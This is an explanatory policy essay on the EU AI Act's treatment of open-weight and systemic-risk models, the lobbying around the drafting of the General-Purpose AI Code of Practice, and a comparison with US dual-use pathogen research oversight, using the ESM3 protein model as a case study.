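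Rightsholders did better than the open-source groups in one respect, because both duties on training data still apply to exempt models. Parliament's draft had required a summary of only copyrighted training data, but the final Act requires a summary of all training content, as Open Future had recommended in May 2023. Open Future wanted this partly because a list of copyrighted works would not address privacy concerns about the use of personal data. The broader summary also served writers and publishers, who wanted to know which works developers had used, though it falls short of the title-by-title list that the European Writers' Council later sought.

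### Drafting the Code

The Commission appointed 13 experts in September 2024 to write the Code of Practice, and about 1,000 participants could comment on the drafts. In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, March 2025), the experts kept the exemption from the transparency measures for qualifying open-source models and acknowledged that safety commitments might need to change for developers who release their weights, because these developers have different tools for managing risk. The final Code makes some allowance for this; for example, the security commitment ends once the weights are public.

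The third draft of the Code had 16 commitments for systemic-risk models, and the final version has ten. The final version isn't necessarily less demanding, since one commitment can contain many measures.

One change between the third draft and the final Code made the rules slightly stricter for open-source developers. The draft required developers to prohibit copyright infringement in their terms of use but exempted open-source models. In the final Code, open-source developers must tell users in the model's documentation that infringing uses are prohibited, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General-Purpose AI Code*. They do not have to change the licence, so the requirement does not threaten its open-source status. Rightsholders wanted changes in this direction, but it is unclear whether they asked for this one.

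Open-source organisations did not all want looser rules. Hugging Face took part as a model provider. Open Future complained that the third draft of the Code did not cover many ways of collecting data, including downloading pirated books.

### Did large companies have privileged access?

In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and its German counterpart LobbyControl accused the Commission of favouring large technology companies. Their report, *Coded for Privileged Access*, draws on insider interviews and leaked lobby papers. Model providers, including 15 US companies, received invitations to separate workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting. About 350 other organisations had to submit questions in advance and vote for the ones they wanted answered, and they could not unmute themselves in meetings. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when the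 organisers told them only minor changes were still possible.

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). This seems inconsistent with the third draft, in which the experts list "provider workshops" among the main features of the process. The drafters had a practical reason to hold these workshops, since they needed to know how companies train and test models, but they could have offered other groups comparable meetings earlier. Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered model developers.

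In lobby papers, Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask the Code's drafters to make "large-scale, illegal discrimination" a risk that was optional to assess. The third draft did so, and the final Code does not include discrimination among the four risks that every signatory must assess. The drafters may have had other reasons, but this is stronger evidence of influence than the companies' better access or anything available for the open-source exemption. The change affects open and closed systemic-risk models equally.

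Groups that wanted a stricter Code objected to this direction. Risto Uuk, of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, said the Commission's efforts to be business-friendly were disproportionately benefiting Big Tech. Another non-profit representative reported that companies had resisted external evaluation and risk mitigation, though less strongly than the copyright rules. The final Code still included external evaluation, with exceptions. In March 2025 Benifei and other members of Parliament wrote to Commissioner Virkkunen that the drafts were watering down the Act, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025).

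On copyright, companies won concessions and then seem to have lost some of them. The second draft required "copyright due diligence" on datasets obtained from others, but the third required only "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". The European Writers' Council, which represents authors' organisations, wanted developers to list every copyrighted work they had used, because authors otherwise can't check whether developers respect their opt-outs. It did not get this, but the final copyright chapter is significantly more demanding than the third draft, according to Freshfields' *The final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

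The pressure continued until the end of drafting. The US government's mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the Code. In the final weeks, Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* accused the Commission of giving leading US companies exclusive access to the latest text.

In June 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The complaint concerned consultants the Commission had hired to support the drafting (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). One of them, Wavestone, won a "Microsoft Partner of the Year" award in 2024. Another, Intellera, belongs to Accenture, which sells generative AI services. Insiders said the consultants organised meetings and summarised comments, so they could have affected which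 arguments reached the drafters. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the two groups consulted, cautioned that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest.

### Who signed

The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI on 10 July 2025. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 organisations that had signed all of it by September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral and Aleph Alpha also signed, although they had campaigned against rules for models in 2023.

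Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter of the Code. When it announced this in July 2025, it called the copyright provisions an overreach and said other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation.

Meta refused to sign the Code. In early 2025 it called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential lobby paper, and its top lobbyist said it would not sign without significant changes. In July, Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the final Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

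DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers of open-weight models, are not on the list either, and neither appears to have explained why. Several of the most important open-weight developers have therefore not committed to the Code, even with its few allowances for open models.

The exemption itself has not changed since the Act became law, and the Digital Omnibus of 2026 left it in place.

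## How do the EU rules differ from dual-use research review in biology?

US oversight of dual-use biology began with a dispute over two flu papers. In 2011 teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each made a form of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from person to person. The researchers wanted to know whether it could evolve to spread easily between people.

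That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that *Nature* and *Science* publish the findings without the details needed to repeat the work. The board had no power to stop the journals. It reversed its advice in March 2012 after reading revised manuscripts, and both papers had appeared in full by the end of June. The Dutch government went further and used EU export controls on dual-use goods to make Fouchier get a licence before he sent his revised paper to *Science*. It then granted the licence.

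*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* traces US policies on enhanced pathogens to these papers. The first policy, the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012), required federal agencies to review the research they funded on certain dangerous pathogens and toxins for dual-use research of concern (DURC). DURC is life-science research whose results others could directly misapply to cause serious harm. If an agency could not reduce the risks in another way, it could classify the research, end the funding or ask the researchers to redact a paper.

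### The 2014 procedure

Two years later, the government assigned part of the reviewing to universities and other research institutions in its *United States Government Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2014). A project needed review if it used one of 15 listed agents, such as Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium or botulinum toxin, and might produce one of seven listed effects. The effects included making an agent more harmful, helping it spread, extending the range of hosts it infects, and making it resistant to vaccines or drugs. Fouchier's experiment would have needed review, because the list of agents includes highly pathogenic bird flu.

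As soon as a project involved a listed agent, the researcher had to refer it to the institutional review entity, a committee of at least five people with enough expertise to judge how others might misuse the work. An institution could set up a new committee, use its existing biosafety committee or hire an outside one. Members could not review a project if they worked on it or had a direct financial interest in it.

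The committee checked whether the project involved a listed agent, then whether it was expected to have a listed effect, and then decided whether it was DURC. If the project met the first two conditions, the institution had to tell the funding agency within 30 days, even if the committee had decided that it was not DURC. The agency could then disagree with the committee's decision.

For a DURC project, the committee weighed the benefits against the risks and drafted a risk-mitigation plan with the researcher. The plan covered how the team would do the experiments and communicate the results. The institution had 90 days to send the draft to the funding agency, which had up to 60 days to finalize it. The research was not supposed to go ahead until the agency had approved the plan, and the committee had to review the plan at least once a year. The government stressed that the DURC label did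 not generally mean scientists should avoid doing or publishing the research.

As a penalty, an agency could cut off federal funding for the project and for other life-science research at the same institution. The policy's requirements applied only to institutions with federal life-science funding, which had to review all their work on the 15 agents, including privately funded projects. The government encouraged other institutions to follow similar procedures.

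### From DURC to a funding ban

In May 2024 the government issued a broader replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024), which divided research into two categories. Category 1 again covered research that combined a listed agent with a listed effect, but the list of agents was longer and the funding agency made the final classification, according to Virginia Tech's *Research Categories applicable to the U.S. Government Policy for Oversight of Dual*. The University of California's *Category 1 and Category 2 Research* explains that Category 2 covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, which also pose a risk of accidents. Neither category included computational models. The government encouraged but did not require institutions to oversee work on models that could directly help someone design a dangerous agent.

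This policy took effect on 6 May 2025, the day after President Trump signed an executive order calling for its replacement. In response, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, terminated some "dangerous gain-of-function" projects abroad, according to a notice from NIH (2025). Such research makes a pathogen more dangerous, for example by helping it spread. NIH suspended support for all other such projects until the new policy was in place, as the University of Maine told its researchers.

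The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) came out on 20 July 2026. A summary of the same name (2026) by ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies, confirms that it replaces the 2024 policy. The new policy bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. It keeps the seven effects almost unchanged but drops the list of agents, so work with any biological agent can now trigger a review if it could seriously harm society.

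If a project might turn out to be dangerous gain-of-function research, the institution's committee must assess it and write a mitigation plan. A new independent federal body then makes a recommendation to the funding agency, normally within 90 days. That body may also audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work raises no such concern. Violators can lose their current federal funding and become ineligible for new life-science funding for up to five years.

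The White House policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. The policy applies once someone proposes to make the agent. The White House will also convene a group to monitor AI in biology. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts this choice with a ban on funding such work.

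SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter rules fear the U.S. policy's vague wording will cause confusion. Their concern is reasonable, because the policy permits "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research after review, yet defines the mitigation plan as "not a plan on how to allow for" such research. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports the American Society for Microbiology's objection that the ban will make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

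The policy is not yet fully in operation. Projects that NIH had already flagged remain paused until NIH sets its own requirements, according to its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Agencies had 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of policy changes with entries up to 16 November, still advised institutions to watch for that guidance. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees.

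### The two regimes compared

| | EU rules for systemic-risk models | US policy of 2014 | US policy of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers review | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | A listed agent and a listed effect | Any biological agent, a listed effect and possible serious harm to society |
| Who reviews | The provider, often with outside testers; the AI Office can check | The institution's committee, then the funder | The committee, a federal review body, then the funder |
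| When | Before release, and again afterwards | Before the research goes ahead, then yearly | Before funding, then at least yearly |
| Can anyone refuse release? | Nobody has to approve it, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw the model | The funder can refuse a plan, including its terms for publication | The funder can refuse money or set terms for sharing results |
| Who is covered | Anyone who supplies such a model commercially in the EU | Institutions with federal life-science funding that work on listed agents, and foreign ones funded for such work | Institutions with federal life-science funding |
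| Main penalty | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Loss of federal funding | Loss of funding and up to five years' ineligibility |

The most important difference for open-weight models is that the AI Act doesn't require a developer to get outside approval before release. Under the 2014 policy, the funder had to approve a plan before the research went ahead, so it could set terms for publication before there were any results. Under the AI Act, a model can be ordered withdrawn after release, but that doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

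The EU rules apply even to companies that have never received public money, and the Commission can fine them. A US funding agency, by contrast, has little power over a company that doesn't want its grants.

US officials look at what the research is about, while the EU's threshold is based on how much compute was used to train the model. A small model that specialises in biology can therefore fall outside the EU rules.

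### ESM3, a model that both regimes miss

ESM3 is a family of protein models that the US company EvolutionaryScale released in 2024. The company trained the models on the amino acid sequences, three-dimensional shapes and functions of proteins. A user supplies part of this information, such as a fragment of a sequence and a desired function, and the model fills in the rest. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters, for non-commercial research. The company offers the larger versions, with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters, only through its own filtered service.

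Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that the EU should regulate ESM3 as a systemic-risk model but currently doesn't. They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier.

Making several steps easier can have a large effect because an attacker must complete all of them. Suppose, for illustration, that someone has a 20% chance at each of the seven steps and that the steps are independent. The chance of completing them all is 0.2^7, or about 1 in 78,000. If a tool raises the chance at four steps to 30%, the overall chance rises to 0.2^3 × 0.3^4, or about 1 in 15,000. That is about five times higher but still small, and it stays near zero if one of the other steps is almost impossible.

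Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are subjective and untested. They also cite researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much real-world risk. EvolutionaryScale removed viral sequences and sequences from agents on a US government control list before training the open version. This reduces the concern, although someone could try to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning.

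Under the AI Act, only a general-purpose model can be classed as a systemic-risk model. Under recital 98, models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, should count as general, and the open version of ESM3 fits that description. However, the Commission's guidelines exclude large models that only forecast the weather, so size and training method are not enough. The Act's definition also requires a model to perform a wide range of distinct tasks. ESM3 can generate sequences, predict structures and annotate functions, but all of these concern proteins.

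The language requirement in the guidelines' rough test is a bigger obstacle. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that "language" means human language, which rules out ESM3. The Commission almost certainly meant this, since it explains that language lets models communicate, store knowledge and reason. However, the guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission calls for case-by-case assessment.

The best textual evidence for regulating ESM3 is in Annex XIII, which gives biological sequences as an example of the inputs and outputs the Commission should consider when designating a systemic-risk model. Lawmakers evidently had biological risks in mind. But the annex applies only to general-purpose models, and a broad model that also processes DNA would fit it more naturally than a protein model does.

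Qureshi and colleagues also make an error about compute. They state that EvolutionaryScale trained the smallest version with 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, ten times the Commission's rough threshold for a general-purpose model. The company reported that figure for the 98-billion-parameter version. If the open version learned from all 771 billion tokens that they mention, the usual formula gives:

6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (7.71 × 10^11) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

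This is about a fifteenth of the threshold, so the open version fails both halves of the Commission's test.

The error affects the remedies that Qureshi and colleagues propose. If the Commission only dropped the language requirement from its guidelines, this would bring in the 98-billion-parameter version of ESM3, which EvolutionaryScale keeps on its own servers, but not the version that anyone can download. The Commission could instead designate the open version directly, which Qureshi and colleagues consider the easiest short-term remedy. It would first have to treat ESM3 as a general-purpose model, contrary to its own guidelines, and EvolutionaryScale could challenge that in court. They also propose amending the Act so that the Commission could designate dangerous models whether or not they are general-purpose, which is slower but legally safer. Another suggestion is to add biological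 models to the EU's export control list, under the successor to the rules that the Dutch government applied to Fouchier.

US reviewers would not have stopped the release either. Training ESM3 involved no work with a listed agent, so the 2014 policy did not apply, and the 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational work by a US company. Reviewers would step in only if a federally funded laboratory proposed to make a dangerous agent designed with the model's help.

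The EU rules treat the language model Llama 3.1 405B the opposite way. Its training compute was above the systemic-risk threshold and nearly 6,000 times what the formula gives for the open ESM3. Meta must therefore assess whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, even though it is a poor tool for designing proteins.

Treating the two kinds of model differently makes some sense, because a language model can guide a novice through many stages of a project, whereas a biological model like ESM3 is mainly useful to people who already know some biology. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) compares two reports that support this distinction. The US National Academies found that specialised biological tools could not yet produce a pandemic-level pathogen on their own, while the research organisation RAND warned that language models were rapidly approaching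 expert performance in biology. But people can use the two kinds of model together, and the EU rules require a risk assessment only for the language model.

### Should AI releases go through a similar review?

Alexei Grinbaum and Laurynas Adomaitis, in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2024), propose adapting the criteria for dual use research of concern (DURC) to language models. They see both advantages and drawbacks in how the framework has worked in biology, but think it could improve AI governance and make the public more aware of what generative AI can do.

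A review of this kind would use a list of dangerous capabilities instead of a list of pathogens. Developers would refer a model to a committee before publishing its weights, and an outside body would have to approve the plan for reducing its risks. The case for such a review is stronger for open-weight models than for closed ones because publication is irreversible, as it was for the flu papers.

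One company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Anthropic, which warned in 2025 that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might increase the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The May 2025 update of DeepSeek's open-weight R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. The comparison shows that companies' practices are inconsistent, but not that R1 was more dangerous, because those benchmarks don't measure how much a model helps with weapons.

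Özcan and colleagues propose making openness depend on demonstrated safety. Most models could remain open, but only vetted researchers could download the weights of models above certain risk thresholds, much as researchers now apply for access to genetic and health data from the UK Biobank. Others could use these models in a controlled environment without holding a copy. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any form of open release.

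Vetted downloads are the weakest part of this plan. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone leaked them within about a week. A controlled environment avoids this problem, but a model available only in that way no longer has open weights.

One objection to DURC-style review is that institutions would judge their own work. A university wants grants and a company wants to launch its product, so both have reasons to find the risk acceptable. The 2014 policy countered this by giving the funder the final say, and the 2026 policy adds the independent body and its audits. This is a reason to copy the outside approval, since the internal committee alone would add little to the EU rules, which already have providers assess their own models.

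Dual-use review in biology is also weak on privately funded work. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* notes that some US rules cover only federally funded research. The government has left private gain-of-function research to a working group. Private money pays for most of the largest AI models, so a review backed only by the threat of losing grants would not cover them. The EU could avoid this gap by adding an approval step to the AI Act, which already applies to private companies, but that would require new legislation.

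Developers could also object to the delay. Under the 2014 policy, drafting and approving a plan could take 150 days after a project was classified as DURC. DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro trails the frontier by a similar length of time, so an open-weight model could be out of date before its release. Delays in the US have been longer since 2025, with some projects paused for about a year and a half while officials wrote new rules.

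Reviewers could limit the delay by starting their review during training and examining only the few most capable models. Developers could also offer the model through their own service during the review, so users would get most of the benefits without waiting. The remaining delay seems acceptable for a model with a serious chance of helping someone cause mass deaths, but not for the great majority of open releases.

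The last objection is that reviewers should count only marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what people can already do with search engines, closed models and other tools. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues make this argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Under their approach, an assessor would identify a specific threat, establish how serious it is without the model and how well existing defences work, and then look for evidence that the model makes the threat worse. When they applied this test to earlier studies of misuse, they found that most had not done enough to establish the added risk.

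This is a sound way to assess a single release, because blocking a model that provides only information people could find in a library would deprive people of it without making anyone safer. But risk can build up unnoticed if each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. If every release raised the risk by 5%, none would look alarming, but 20 in a row would raise it by about 165%. Reviewers could avoid this problem by measuring every model against the tools available on a fixed date. The Code of Practice similarly restricts which reference models a provider may use to skip external evaluation.
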